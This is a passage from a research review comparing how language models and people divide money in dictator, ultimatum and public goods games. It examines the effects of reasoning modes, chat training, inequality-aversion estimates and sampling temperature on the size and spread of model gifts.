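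By these numbers, the models gave between two and a half and four and a half times as much as people, a far larger gap than the 41 to 68% in the other Perm study. The gap is larger mainly because the human participants gave so little. The models' gifts, at 36 to 42% of the sum, were not especially high. How much more a model gives than people therefore depends as much on which people it is compared with as on the model.

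Rambler reports that Qwen and a small GPT-4 model were the most generous in the larger study, and that Grok was among the closest to human players. In the gender study, Grok-4 was among the most generous and Qwen3 among the least. The participant profiles and differences between model versions may have contributed to this reversal. Einwiller and colleagues also found Qwen less generous than the other models they tested, but they used a much smaller and older version.

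DeepSeek models differ just as much in their behavior. Rambler lists DeepSeek among the models closest to people. V3 gave about half in Einwiller and colleagues' study, while DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' study. Unlike V3, R1 is a reasoning model, but it was also advised to give as little as possible, so these results alone can't show which difference mattered.

Results for the GPT-5 family conflict in the opposite direction. Araujo and Uhlig found that GPT-5-mini offered 7.5% on average in the ultimatum game. The GPT-5 model that Polachek and colleagues tested offered 45%, even though their instructions recommended the minimum. Their model was larger than GPT-5-mini, and their prompt also told it to respond as a human. Repeating that instruction raised most models' offers.

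Gemini 1.5 Pro's results conflicted most sharply between the studies. It often offered $90 to $99 out of $100 in Xie and colleagues' study, but only about 2% in Polachek and colleagues' study, which asked only for the responder's amount. The low offers fit the suspicion that the model had mixed up the two players' shares in the earlier study, although the advice to offer the minimum could also have produced them. Repeating Xie and colleagues' game with the same wording but a separate, clearly labelled amount for each player would show whether a mix-up caused the high offers.

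## Reasoning models that give less

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, gave almost nothing as a dictator, but this is weak evidence about reasoning models because advice to give as little as possible may have contributed to the result. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) made a cleaner comparison by giving R1 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek V3 the same neutral prompt.

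### Five pairs of models

The study tested ten models in five pairs, each with a version that reasons explicitly and one that does not. Every model played six games, with 100 separate runs of each game at default settings. In the dictator game, the sum to divide was 100 points. Each game had a single wording, so the standard deviations (in parentheses) measure how much a model's responses varied across runs of the same prompt.

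| Family | Average gift without reasoning | Average gift with reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 49.6 (4.0) | o1: 42.0 (18.3) | −7.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 47.3 (10.2) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 29.7 (18.8) | −17.6 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 48.8 (4.3) | R1: 27.6 (4.2) | −21.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 41.0 (9.6) | The same model with extended thinking: 32.1 (5.4) | −8.9 |
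| Alibaba | Qwen3-30B: 50.0 (0.0) | The same model with thinking on: 9.9 (19.2) | −40.1 |

All five drops are statistically significant. R1 still gave more than a quarter of its points, which suggests that the advice to give the minimum helped lower its gifts in Polachek and colleagues' study.

Li and Shirado told the model in the prompt that future interaction was uncertain, to avoid the changes in behavior that occur when players know a round is the last. But this wording implies that the partner might later return the favor, so some of these gifts may be strategic, unlike gifts in an ordinary dictator game.

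### A lower peak or a second one

Reasoning lowered the average in every pair, but it changed the distribution in different ways. GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99 of its 100 runs. o1 gave nothing in 16, and its published mean and standard deviation tell us what it did in the others. If the remaining 84 answers were all 50, the mean would be 0.84 × 50 = 42.0, and the standard deviation would be

$$50\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16} = 18.3$$

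Both figures match the published ones, which together account for almost all of o1's gifts. So o1's most common gift was still half, and its average fell because a second, smaller peak appeared at zero.

Qwen3-30B gave 50 every time with thinking off. With thinking on, its answers probably have the same two peaks with the weights reversed. A mix of 79 gifts of nothing and 21 gifts of about 47 would match their mean and standard deviation. Other mixes would too, but the answers must include some large gifts among many very small ones.

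DeepSeek-R1's answers were grouped as tightly as V3's, but around 28 rather than 49. Three gifts of 30 for every gift of 20 would come very close to its published figures. Claude's average also fell, and its answers became less varied. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's answers were too spread out for a single narrow peak, but not spread out enough for a mixture of only 0 and 50, which would have a standard deviation of about 25 at that average. The model must therefore have given some other amounts.

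R1 gives almost exactly the human average of 28%, but its distribution matches people's poorly. The simplified population used earlier, where half of the dictators give nothing and half give 50, can serve as the human benchmark. GPT-4o's Wasserstein distance from it is about 25 points, and R1's is about 22. o1's distance is 17 points, even though its average gift is much higher than the human average, because it produces both of the common human answers. If Qwen's gifts follow the mixture above, its distance is about 15 points.

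Sampling a chain of reasoning is one possible source of the extra spread. If r is a chain and g is the gift, the probability of a gift is

$$p(g) = \sum_r p(r)\,p(g \mid r)$$

Each chain of reasoning might lead to a single answer with near certainty. The gifts would still vary if small differences early in the text led some chains toward sharing and others toward keeping everything. This variation would come from differences between arguments, and need not resemble the variation between people. A researcher could test this with an open model such as Qwen3 by keeping one chain fixed and sampling only the final number many times. If the gifts stop varying, the variation came from differences between the chains.

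The results for R1 and Claude show that reasoning doesn't always widen the distribution of responses. Their chains of thought may have differed in wording but reached nearly the same conclusion each time.

### Which comparison isolates reasoning

Three of the pairs consist of separately trained models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December, and the two may differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that models in a family have similar training data and architecture, and they treat reasoning as the main difference. That is plausible, but different preference training could also have made o1 less generous.

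The Claude and Qwen comparisons are stronger evidence that reasoning itself lowers the gift, because each keeps the model and prompt the same and only turns thinking mode on. But the size of the effect varies widely, with the gift falling 9 points for Claude and 40 for Qwen. Thinking mode also uses a way of reasoning that the model learned in training, so a model trained to reason differently might think just as long without giving less.

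Li and Shirado manipulated reasoning most directly in a different game, a public goods game in which four players start with 100 points each and decide whether to contribute them all to a shared pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally, so each contribution returns only 50 points to the contributor but raises the group's total by 100. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of runs when it answered in a single step. The rate fell to about 40% when the prompt required five or six reasoning steps, and to 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

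The model and the game stayed the same, so this experiment supports the claim that the instruction caused the difference. It is less certain that deliberation caused it. The request for a second answer told GPT-4o to consider the outcomes and respond again, which might suggest that its first answer was unsatisfactory. In one five-step run, the last step was about maximizing self-interest, although the game's instructions give the player no such goal. The model may have taken a request for careful analysis as a request for the most profitable choice.

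The result can't simply carry over to the dictator game, where no choice increases the total. Li and Shirado did not test step-by-step instructions there. Such a test would be easy to run with GPT-4o and would show whether the same model stops giving half when it has to spell out its reasons.

The other games also suggest that models don't always give less because they have become more selfish in general. With extended thinking, Claude still cooperated in 96 of 100 runs of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed in 93 of 100 runs of the public goods game. By contrast, DeepSeek V3, without any explicit reasoning, gave about half as a dictator but cooperated in only three of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. At least in that model, the tendency to divide a sum equally is evidently separate from the willingness to cooperate.

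The study takes its title from a 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, in which people who decided quickly were more likely to cooperate. Li and Shirado see the same pattern in the models. They acknowledge that later experiments testing this pattern in people had mixed results.

### What reasoning models will accept

In the ultimatum game, Li and Shirado asked the models, as responders, for the lowest offer they would accept, so the results don't show how much these models would offer as proposers.

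| Family | Lowest acceptable offer without reasoning | Lowest acceptable offer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10.0 (11.8) | 6.8 (14.2) |
| Google | 9.2 (3.6) | 7.6 (8.8) |
| DeepSeek | 10.0 (11.5) | 21.9 (3.4) |
| Anthropic | 20.1 (0.7) | 22.1 (2.9) |
| Alibaba | 27.5 (14.0) | 21.2 (18.2) |

With reasoning, the minimum offers that models would accept fell in three families, though only slightly for OpenAI and Google, and rose in the other two. They should have fallen in all five if reasoning simply made models more selfish. R1 gave much less than V3 as a dictator, but its minimum as a responder was more than twice V3's, which is odd for a pure payoff maximizer.

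GPT-4o was inconsistent in a different way. It gave half to its partner but would accept as little as 10 points in return. This doesn't rule out a norm of equal division, since a player who follows one might still accept a bad offer to avoid losing points. But GPT-4o also punished unfairness towards others more often than unfairness towards itself. When one player took points from another, it gave up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the offender in 98 of 100 runs. When its own partner failed to give, it punished in only 13 of 100. This fits an assistant that has learned to put others first better than one that applies the same rule to everybody. o1 punished less often in both situations, in 59 runs when another player was wronged and 4 when it was wronged itself.

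The spread of the minimums doesn't follow the spread of the gifts. R1's and V3's gifts were about equally varied, but R1's minimums were much less varied than V3's. Turning on extended thinking made Claude's gifts less varied but its minimums more varied. Reasoning therefore has no consistent effect on spread, even within one family.

### Money as the default goal

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) includes a dictator experiment in which models chose how many whole dollars to give from sums of $5 to $15. The experiment used several wordings and tested two sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off. Its neutral condition could in principle repeat the Qwen comparison above, but the paper uses that condition as the baseline for gifts under induced sadness and reports the standardized difference. That difference doesn't show how large the neutral gifts were, so we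 can't tell from it whether thinking lowered them.

The experiment also can't show how much a model's responses vary within a condition, because the models always produced the most likely next token, as they would at a temperature of zero.

The choice of sums also makes equal splits harder to measure, because six of the eleven are odd and a model limited to whole dollars can't divide them equally. A model that split every sum as equally as possible would give away an average of 46.9% if it always rounded down and 53.1% if it always rounded up. The odd sums could still be useful, since the way a model rounds shows whom it favors when an exact split is impossible.

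Tak and colleagues found clearer effects of thinking in choices between a gamble and a certain payment. With thinking on, Qwen3 switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the certain payment. Many non-thinking models barely responded to the difference between the two amounts. The prompts didn't tell the models to maximize their earnings, yet the thinking models behaved as if that were the goal.

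This suggests that reasoning could lower a dictator's gift by leading the model to treat the payoff as a score, which it maximizes by keeping everything. But a dictator who always prefers an equal split is consistent too, so the tests of rational choice that thinking models pass more often would not count that preference as an error.

Thinking models don't try to make the most money in every task, either. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 would pay $7.89 on average for a set of ordinary objects but would sell them for $5.17. People usually ask more to sell an object than they would pay for it. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to quote fair prices instead of protecting their own interests.

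### Newer reasoning models

The ten models that Li and Shirado tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) covers Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 in a game with several rounds. These three models responded more to their partner's play than non-reasoning models did, and they behaved fairly similarly to each other until the last round, where they diverged. They also cooperated every time in a harmony game, in which cooperation is the best choice even for a selfish player. So newer reasoning models do cooperate when the incentives favor it, but this isn't evidence of generosity. These games also don't measure how much the models would give to a partner who can't respond.

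*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) supports the earlier public goods result, finding that reasoning models free-ride much more than traditional ones. GPT-5-mini's low offers in the ultimatum game may show a similar pattern when players divide a fixed sum, but Araujo and Uhlig had no non-reasoning version of the model for comparison.

### A default that reasoning can override

Qwen3-30B gave away half the points every time when it answered without thinking first and far less when it thought first. Points are worth nothing to it in either mode, so having nothing to gain isn't enough to make a model generous. It may still contribute, if a model with no stake in the outcome adopts whatever goal the prompt or its own reasoning suggests.

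The same comparison shows that even a model that always splits equally when it answers directly can do otherwise when it reasons. A norm from chat training could still make the equal split the model's default, which it abandons once it works through the payoffs. Li and Shirado offer a similar explanation in an earlier version of their paper. They attribute the spontaneous giving to reinforcement learning that rewards human prosocial values, and the greed to reasoning techniques first developed to beat experts at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

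The second half of that explanation works better for the public goods game than for the dictator game. A model that treated a public goods game like poker would miss the chance for everyone to gain. The dictator game offers no such chance, because every point the partner receives is a point the dictator loses. Something else must explain why a reasoning model keeps more points in that game.

Two other reasoning models, R1 and Claude, gave 28 and 32 on average, which is close to what people give and well above the selfish answer. Their reasoning may have drawn on published results about people playing the dictator game. If so, it corrected a mistaken picture of typical behavior, but it also reduced a varied population to its average, as one version of the flattening explanation predicts. Or the models may have reached about 30 as a compromise between keeping everything and sharing equally,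 without considering what people do. The chains of reasoning could help distinguish these explanations. If the human average regularly appears in R1's reasoning before it chooses 30, a researcher could remove that passage, let the model finish from there, and see whether the gift changes.

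## What chat training does to the offer and to its spread

Chat training is the usual explanation for models' habit of giving half, which reasoning can override. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, leans towards this explanation, arguing that such training can tilt models towards socially desirable answers. It also estimates how strong a dislike of inequality the models' offers imply.

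### Offers from three points of view

Cook and colleagues tested ten models that anyone can download. In their version of the dictator game, unlike the usual one, the recipient can refuse the offer. If the recipient refuses, the dictator keeps the whole sum, so a selfish dictator still has no reason to offer anything.

In the game's three versions, the model divides money with the user, plays as Player A and divides it with Player B, or advises Player A. The table gives the offers, as percentages of the sum, that the published regressions imply when the prompt asks for no explanation. The size of the sum hardly mattered.

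| Model | Dividing with the user | Playing as Player A | Advising Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51 | 54 | 53 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49 | 49 | 44 |
| Phi 4 | 54 | 45 | 52 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36 | 44 | 30 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34 | 47 | 35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46 | 45 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29 | 51 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 16 | 44 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

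As Player A, eight of the ten models offered between 44% and 54%. Several offered almost nothing as advisers, which Cook and colleagues take as a sign that the model's role matters. But of the three prompts, only the adviser's states a goal, which is for Player A to get as many points as possible, and the models may simply have followed it.

The first version tests a simple form of the trained-norm explanation. If chat training teaches a model to please the user, the model should be most generous when the user receives the money. Five of the models instead offered the user less than they offered Player B (28 points less for Mistral Small 3.1), so they hadn't simply learned to give the user more.

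Some of the models may also have answered as if they were playing the ultimatum game. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. Gemma defended a minimal offer on the grounds that the other player would probably take something over nothing. Both arguments fit the ultimatum game but not this one, because a refusal costs this dictator nothing. Cook and colleagues note that the models often drew on the academic literature, and these two seem to have drawn on research about the ultimatum game.

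### The threshold at one half

Cook and colleagues measure preferences from offers using the model of inequality aversion that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). As in the earlier analysis of ultimatum offers, a player loses α in utility for every dollar they are behind and β for every dollar they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α.

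Suppose a dictator divides a sum of 1, giving s and keeping 1 − s. As long as s is no more than half, the dictator is ahead by 1 − 2s, so

$$U = (1-s) - \beta(1-2s) = (1-\beta) + (2\beta-1)s$$

Until the split is equal, giving one more dollar costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two, which adds 2β to utility. Past that point, each further dollar lowers utility by 1 + 2α, as it does for a proposer. The dictator therefore gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below 0.5.

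Fehr and Schmidt's function gives a simple account of the two peaks in human giving. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) reports that, to match earlier ultimatum experiments, they assumed that β, the strength of a person's dislike of being ahead, is 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%. In a dictator game, 60% would give nothing and 40% would give half, so the average gift would be 20%, with a standard deviation of about 24 points. Real people also give 10%, 20% or 30%, which the function can't explain. Fehr and Schmidt concede that some dictators' dislike of being ahead is probably not linear.

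The average β in that imagined population is 0.315. A player with that β gives nothing, although the population gives 20% on average. Nunnari and Pozzi's estimate of the human average, pooled from 40 articles, is 0.331, which is also below the threshold for giving. So a model with the average human preference would keep all the money. To give as much as people do on average, it would need a preference that few people have.

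A player with one fixed β also gives the same answer every time, so if a model is a single player of this kind, its fixed β explains its repetition too. But o1 usually gave half and sometimes gave nothing, which the function can't explain unless o1's β changed from run to run.

The function also fails to fit the altruistic mode that Araujo and Uhlig describe. If we drop Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions and let α be negative, the player enjoys being behind. With α below −0.5, utility rises with every dollar given beyond half, and the player may do best by giving everything. But a constant offer of 70% is still never the best choice.

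### How averse to inequality are the models?

Real answers vary a little, so Cook and colleagues use the same kind of probabilistic choice rule as Mei and colleagues, with an added noise parameter λ:

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{U(s)/\lambda}}{\sum_{k} e^{U(k)/\lambda}}$$

The sum runs over the possible offers, in steps of 10%. A small λ means that the player nearly always picks the best offer, and a large λ means that the choice is close to random. Cook and colleagues then look for the α, β and λ that make each model's answers most probable. (They swap the letters α and β and report logarithms. The figures here follow Fehr and Schmidt's notation and are converted back.)

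For eight models, the estimated β lies between about 1.5 and 3.7. Llama 4 Maverick's is 0.17, and Gemma has no estimate because its answers never varied. Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models show notably stronger inequality aversion than people do.

The estimates are hard to believe if taken literally. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out a β of 1 or more because such a player would throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead by a dollar. OLMo 2's estimated β of 3.7 implies that it would throw away money whenever it was ahead, but nobody tested whether it would.

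The published formula also can't determine how large β is. The offer probabilities depend only on two ratios, (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ, which are not enough to recover three unknowns. Phi 4's estimates are a β of 1.48, an α of 1.82 and a λ of 0.31. Apart from rounding, values of 0.99, 0.66 and 0.16 would give each offer the same probability as those estimates do, and so would 0.75, 0.08 and 0.08. The data do show whether a model's β is above or below 0.5, because offers cluster at half when it is above and at zero when it is below.

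We can therefore safely conclude only that eight of the models behave like players with a β above 0.5. The human average is about 0.33, but 40% of people in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population are also above 0.5, and they would make much the same choices as the models.

The human figures in the comparison also seem to contain an error. Cook and colleagues cite an average of about 0.42 for the dislike of being ahead, but Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), an earlier version of the meta-analysis, reports averages of 0.426 for the dislike of being *behind* and 0.290 for the dislike of being ahead. Correcting this would widen the gap between models and people.

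### Hiding the game and changing the activations

Cook and colleagues tried to shift these choices by disguising the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth a fixed amount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as in their dictator game, with the discount in place of the gift. The two Llama 4 models offered no discount, and most of the other models' offers moved towards zero.

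The researchers think the disguise works partly because it makes models rely less on what they have read about these games, but it also changes who owns the money. The pot in the dictator game belongs to nobody until someone divides it, whereas the trader already owns the currency. People stop splitting equally when they have paid for their position, as in Güth and Tietz's auctions, so a person who splits windfalls equally might well refuse to sell at half price.

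The exceptions, Phi 4 and Gemma, are more informative. In another disguised version, the user has yen to exchange and can sell them to an acquaintance at a discount. Phi 4 suggested a discount of about 53%, which did not change significantly when the buyer was the user's best friend. Hardly anyone would think fairness requires selling yen at half their value, so Phi 4 seems to have a habit of answering "half" even where the norm doesn't apply. Gemma moved in the other direction, from giving nothing in the ordinary game to about 13% when the choice was about a rent reduction.

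The second method changes the model's internal activations. The researchers wrote pairs of trading prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They recorded the activations for both prompts and took the difference, which they call a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model processes a new prompt pushes its answer towards either rational optimizing or fairness.

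The vector came only from trading prompts, but it also worked in the ordinary dictator game. Pushing towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards fairness moved them towards half. Even Gemma began to share when the push was extreme. This agrees with the feature experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, where the same internal adjustments affected several games. Training evidently hasn't erased the models' ability to represent selfish play as well as fair play. But these experiments don't show when the fair answer became the default.

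### How preference training can narrow answers

In a common form of chat training, raters choose between pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, or reward. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the distribution that this procedure aims for:

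$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\tau}$$

Here π₀(a) is the probability of answer a before this training, r(a) is its reward, and τ is the strength of the penalty. When τ is small, training can shift the probabilities far from π₀ to increase reward.

To apply this to the dictator game, suppose the starting model copies Fehr and Schmidt's population, giving nothing 60% of the time and half 40% of the time. Suppose also that 73% of raters prefer the equal split when they compare the two. In the usual model of such comparisons, this corresponds to a reward difference of 1.

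| Penalty strength τ | Share of answers giving half | Average gift | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20 | 24 |
| 1 | 64% | 32 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 49 | 8 |

When training uses a strong penalty, the average gift rises by 12 points and the spread barely changes. A weak penalty can also let the average rise, but it narrows the answers, so that a preference more than a quarter of the raters don't share becomes nearly unanimous. Xiao and others, cited by Shapira and colleagues, call this preference collapse and treat it as built into the method.

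The formula also allows offers above half, and it expresses the politeness account of them mathematically. If raters reward self-sacrifice and the starting model sometimes gives away $70, training can make that offer the most common one.

Raters may also reward an answer because it sounds familiar. In 2025, Jiayi Zhang and co-authors (a different team from the one that studied altruism in Llama) called this typicality bias and argued that it is an important cause of lost variety. One can model this bias by adding a bonus to the reward proportional to the logarithm of π₀(a). If raters have no other preference, training then raises every original probability to some power greater than one and rescales the results, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

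How this changes the average depends on where the model started. With a power of 4, a model that gave nothing 60% of the time would now do so about 84% of the time, and its average gift would fall from 20% to 8%. A model that had learned from its training text that 60% of people give half would move to 84% equal splits. So familiarity can explain why answers become narrow, but it can explain why they settle on half only if half was already the model's most common answer.

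The same team proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answters with a probability for each, instead of one answer. A researcher could ask for five possible gifts and sample from them using the stated probabilities. This might recover variety that the model learned but no longer shows, although the probabilities would only be as accurate as the model's representation of people.

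The early evidence that models lose variety comes from tasks other than fairness games. Robert Kirk and co-authors reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback significantly reduced the diversity of models' output. In the same year, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu published replications of 14 survey experiments with a GPT-3.5 model. They could not analyze six of the replications because the model gave nearly the same answer in every run, even to questions about politics and morality on which people disagree. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. The GPT-3.5 model had also already been through chat training, so the survey result doesn't show which stage of training narrowed its answers.

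### Base and chat versions of the same model

Claims about how chat training affects play in these games often rest on indirect evidence. For example, *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* attributes GPT-4o's behavior in ultimatum bargaining to training on human feedback, because the behavior hardly changed when another model reworded the prompts. This makes it unlikely that the prompts' wording caused the behavior, but rewording would have had just as little effect on a habit GPT-4o learned from internet text.

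A better test compares a chat model with the base model it was trained from. Teo (2026) does this for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using a public goods game similar to Li and Shirado's. Each of the four players has 20 tokens per round and can contribute any number of them. Teo ran 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, wording and type of training, half of them with base models.

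The chat versions contributed more in the first round than the base versions, and the type of training affected these contributions more than any other setting did. If Teo measures contributions as a share of the endowment, as the size of the figures suggests, the gap is about a quarter of the endowment, or five tokens. The spread of first-round contributions was almost the same for both. Here chat training seems to have shifted the whole distribution upwards without narrowing it, much as in the row for τ = 1 in the table above.

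This is one working draft about one family of models, and it averages over sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which could hide narrowing in the larger ones. Base models may also give scattered answers because they don't follow the instructions, which would add spread unrelated to human variety. Contributing to a pool also differs from dividing a fixed sum, and models can behave differently across games. DeepSeek V3, for example, gave about half in the dictator game but almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

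Shapira and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with 120 pairs of base and chat models, but they asked the models to predict people's choices. The data cover 10,050 human decisions, such as whether to accept a proposed division of money, in games with several rounds. For each decision, they read off the probability that the model assigned to each option. They then measured how well these probabilities correlated with what people did.

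Base models predicted better than their chat-trained versions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. They still led by about five to one whether both versions received plain text or both received the chat format, so the format doesn't explain the result. Telling the models to act as a fair or a selfish person made little difference.

In the first round of the bargaining game, before the players had any history with each other, the result reversed, and chat models predicted play better in 61 of 93 comparisons. They also did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people play only once. The dictator and ultimatum games are also played only once, so if the pattern carries over, chat training may not have made models worse at predicting play in them and may even have helped.

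Shapira and colleagues explain the whole pattern as a normative bias, meaning that chat models predict what people approve of. But "normative" covers two different standards here. The researchers describe the answers that raters reward as cooperative and fair, yet their direct evidence from one-shot games is that chat models' predictions are closer to the Nash equilibrium, game theory's solution for self-interested players. These standards conflict in the dictator game, where the fair choice is to give half and the self-interested choice is to give nothing, so a shift towards equilibrium would make models less generous there.

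A model can also have a high correlation and still get the spread or the average wrong. Suppose people accept three offers at rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. A model that predicts 48%, 50% and 52% gets a perfect correlation but misses nearly all the variation. A model that predicts 70%, 80% and 90% also gets a perfect correlation, but its average is 30 points too high.

Neither study compares base and chat versions of a model as dictators or as ultimatum proposers, so the claim that chat training causes the equal splits and the narrow answers rests on evidence from other tasks. Researchers could easily test it directly with OLMo 2, which gives slightly more than half as a chat model. Cook and colleagues describe OLMo 2 as fully open, with public training code, data samples and checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training). A researcher could present the same game to each checkpoint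 as text to complete, read off the probability of every possible gift, and see when the average reaches half and when the spread shrinks, which might be at different stages.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore human variety

If chat training does narrow the answers, raising the temperature could widen them again, since it makes unlikely answers more likely. If typicality bias were the only cause, the right temperature would undo the narrowing exactly, as long as the model gives its answer in a single step. For example, training that raises every probability to the power of 4 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.25, and sampling at a temperature of 4 would reverse it.

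Raising the temperature can't undo a reward for a particular answer. The model in the last row of the earlier table gives half 97% of the time and nothing 3% of the time. At a temperature of 2 it gives half about 86% of the time, and at a temperature of 4 about 71%. The figure never drops below 50%, because a higher temperature brings probabilities closer together without changing their order. The original population gave half only 40% of the time. In the MobLab data the most common human gift was almost certainly nothing, so a model that favors half will have the wrong most common answer at every temperature.

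When there are more than two possible answers, raising the temperature also adds variety unlike that found among people. It raises the probability of every unlikely answer, including amounts that people rarely choose and text that isn't an answer at all. Human answers vary because some people consistently keep everything and others consistently share, whereas a high temperature makes a single model's answers vary more between runs.

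Teo's results fit this reasoning. Higher temperatures widened the spread of first-round contributions, but only around a single peak. Teo compared the models' contributions with those of 96 people, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average gap was about 0.4 to 0.5 for every model size. In a second game, where players guess two thirds of the group's average guess, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 44.44 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, temperatures in the usual range make no visible difference.

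Pooling answers from different settings worked better, raising the relative spread from 0.109 for a single setting to 0.179, close to the human figure of 0.200. But the extra spread comes from differences between the settings, so whether the mixture resembles a human population depends on which settings the researcher includes and how much weight each gets.

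## Whether models mistake the fairness norm for what people do

Chat training could make a model overestimate how fairly people behave, or it could leave that estimate accurate and teach the model to answer with what people should do. Either way the model gives half, so we can't tell from its gifts alone which happened.

Researchers can separate the two possibilities by asking a model to choose what it would give, predict what people give, and judge what one ought to give. Most experiments with these games include only the choice, and some prompts do not clearly distinguish choosing from predicting. For example, Polachek and colleagues told models to respond as a human, and repeating the instruction raised most models' offers. A model could have read that instruction as a request to choose or to predict.

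### What people approve of

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people the third question, using a method that Krupka and Weber introduced in 2013. Participants read about a dictator with £10 and rated each whole-pound gift, from £0 to £10, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen gift matched the most common rating. The bonus rewards people for knowing what others approve of, so the method measures a shared norm more than private opinion.

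The 1,153 participants were a representative British sample from September 2025. For half of them, the dictator was a person, and for the other half, it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups gave the equal split the highest average rating. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published regression implies a rating of 0.78 when a person divides the money and 0.58 when a model does. Both groups rated giving nothing lowest, at −0.75 and −0.85 respectively.

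Participants approved less of the model than of the person for eight of the eleven gifts, including every gift below half. The rating form's wording may have contributed to this, because it listed whatever the dictator kept as going to the model, although the model was supposed to be acting for someone. People who saw no reason for a program to keep £8 might therefore have rated a £2 gift lower.

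The ratings are also asymmetric around an equal split. When a person divides the money, a gift of £6 scores 0.52 and a gift of £4 only 0.18. A player who wants approval but isn't sure of the exact norm should therefore err on the side of giving more, which might explain some gifts slightly above half.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated refusals in the ultimatum game, not offers. They judged refusing an offer of more than half the money less inappropriate when a model had made the offer on someone's behalf. The effect was modest, since refusing an offer of all $10 still scored about −0.41 when it came from a model, compared with −0.58 when it came from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be too generous with the money of the person it acts for.

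### GPT-4's forecasts for 108 experiments

The best-known test of the second question used an early GPT-4 that OpenAI has long since replaced. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) collected the instructions of 108 dictator experiments from 38 articles and 12 countries for *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*. They pasted each set into a fresh chat and asked GPT-4 to imagine 1,000 people from the experiment's country and estimate how many would make each choice.

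In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6% on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4% and guessed too high in 74 of the games. The researchers could also compare whole distributions for 41 games. The table shows the three most important gifts beside the British ratings, which come from different people.

| Gift | Approval if a person divides | Approval if a model divides | People who gave it | GPT-4's prediction |
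|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.75 | −0.85 | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 0.78 | 0.58 | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 0.13 | 0.20 | 8.5% | 21.6% |

People most often give nothing, even though that is the choice they approve of least. A model that mistook the fairness norm for a description of behavior would predict too many equal splits and too few people who keep everything. GPT-4 predicted too few of both. It also expected two and a half times as many people to give everything as actually did, as the last row shows. Those extra full givers alone would raise the predicted average by 13 points, while the missing equal splits would lower it by 5.

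The shortage of equal splits in GPT-4's predictions is less certain than the table suggests, because GPT-4 often answered in ranges and Capraro and colleagues spread each range evenly over steps of 10%. In a Finnish experiment with €16, GPT-4 put 250 people in a group giving €5 to €9 and described them as giving about half, but only about 62 of them counted as giving half after the conversion. The paper gives a second figure for GPT-4's predicted equal splits, 23.6%, which apparently covers all the standard games. But neither figure is higher than the human 25.9%.

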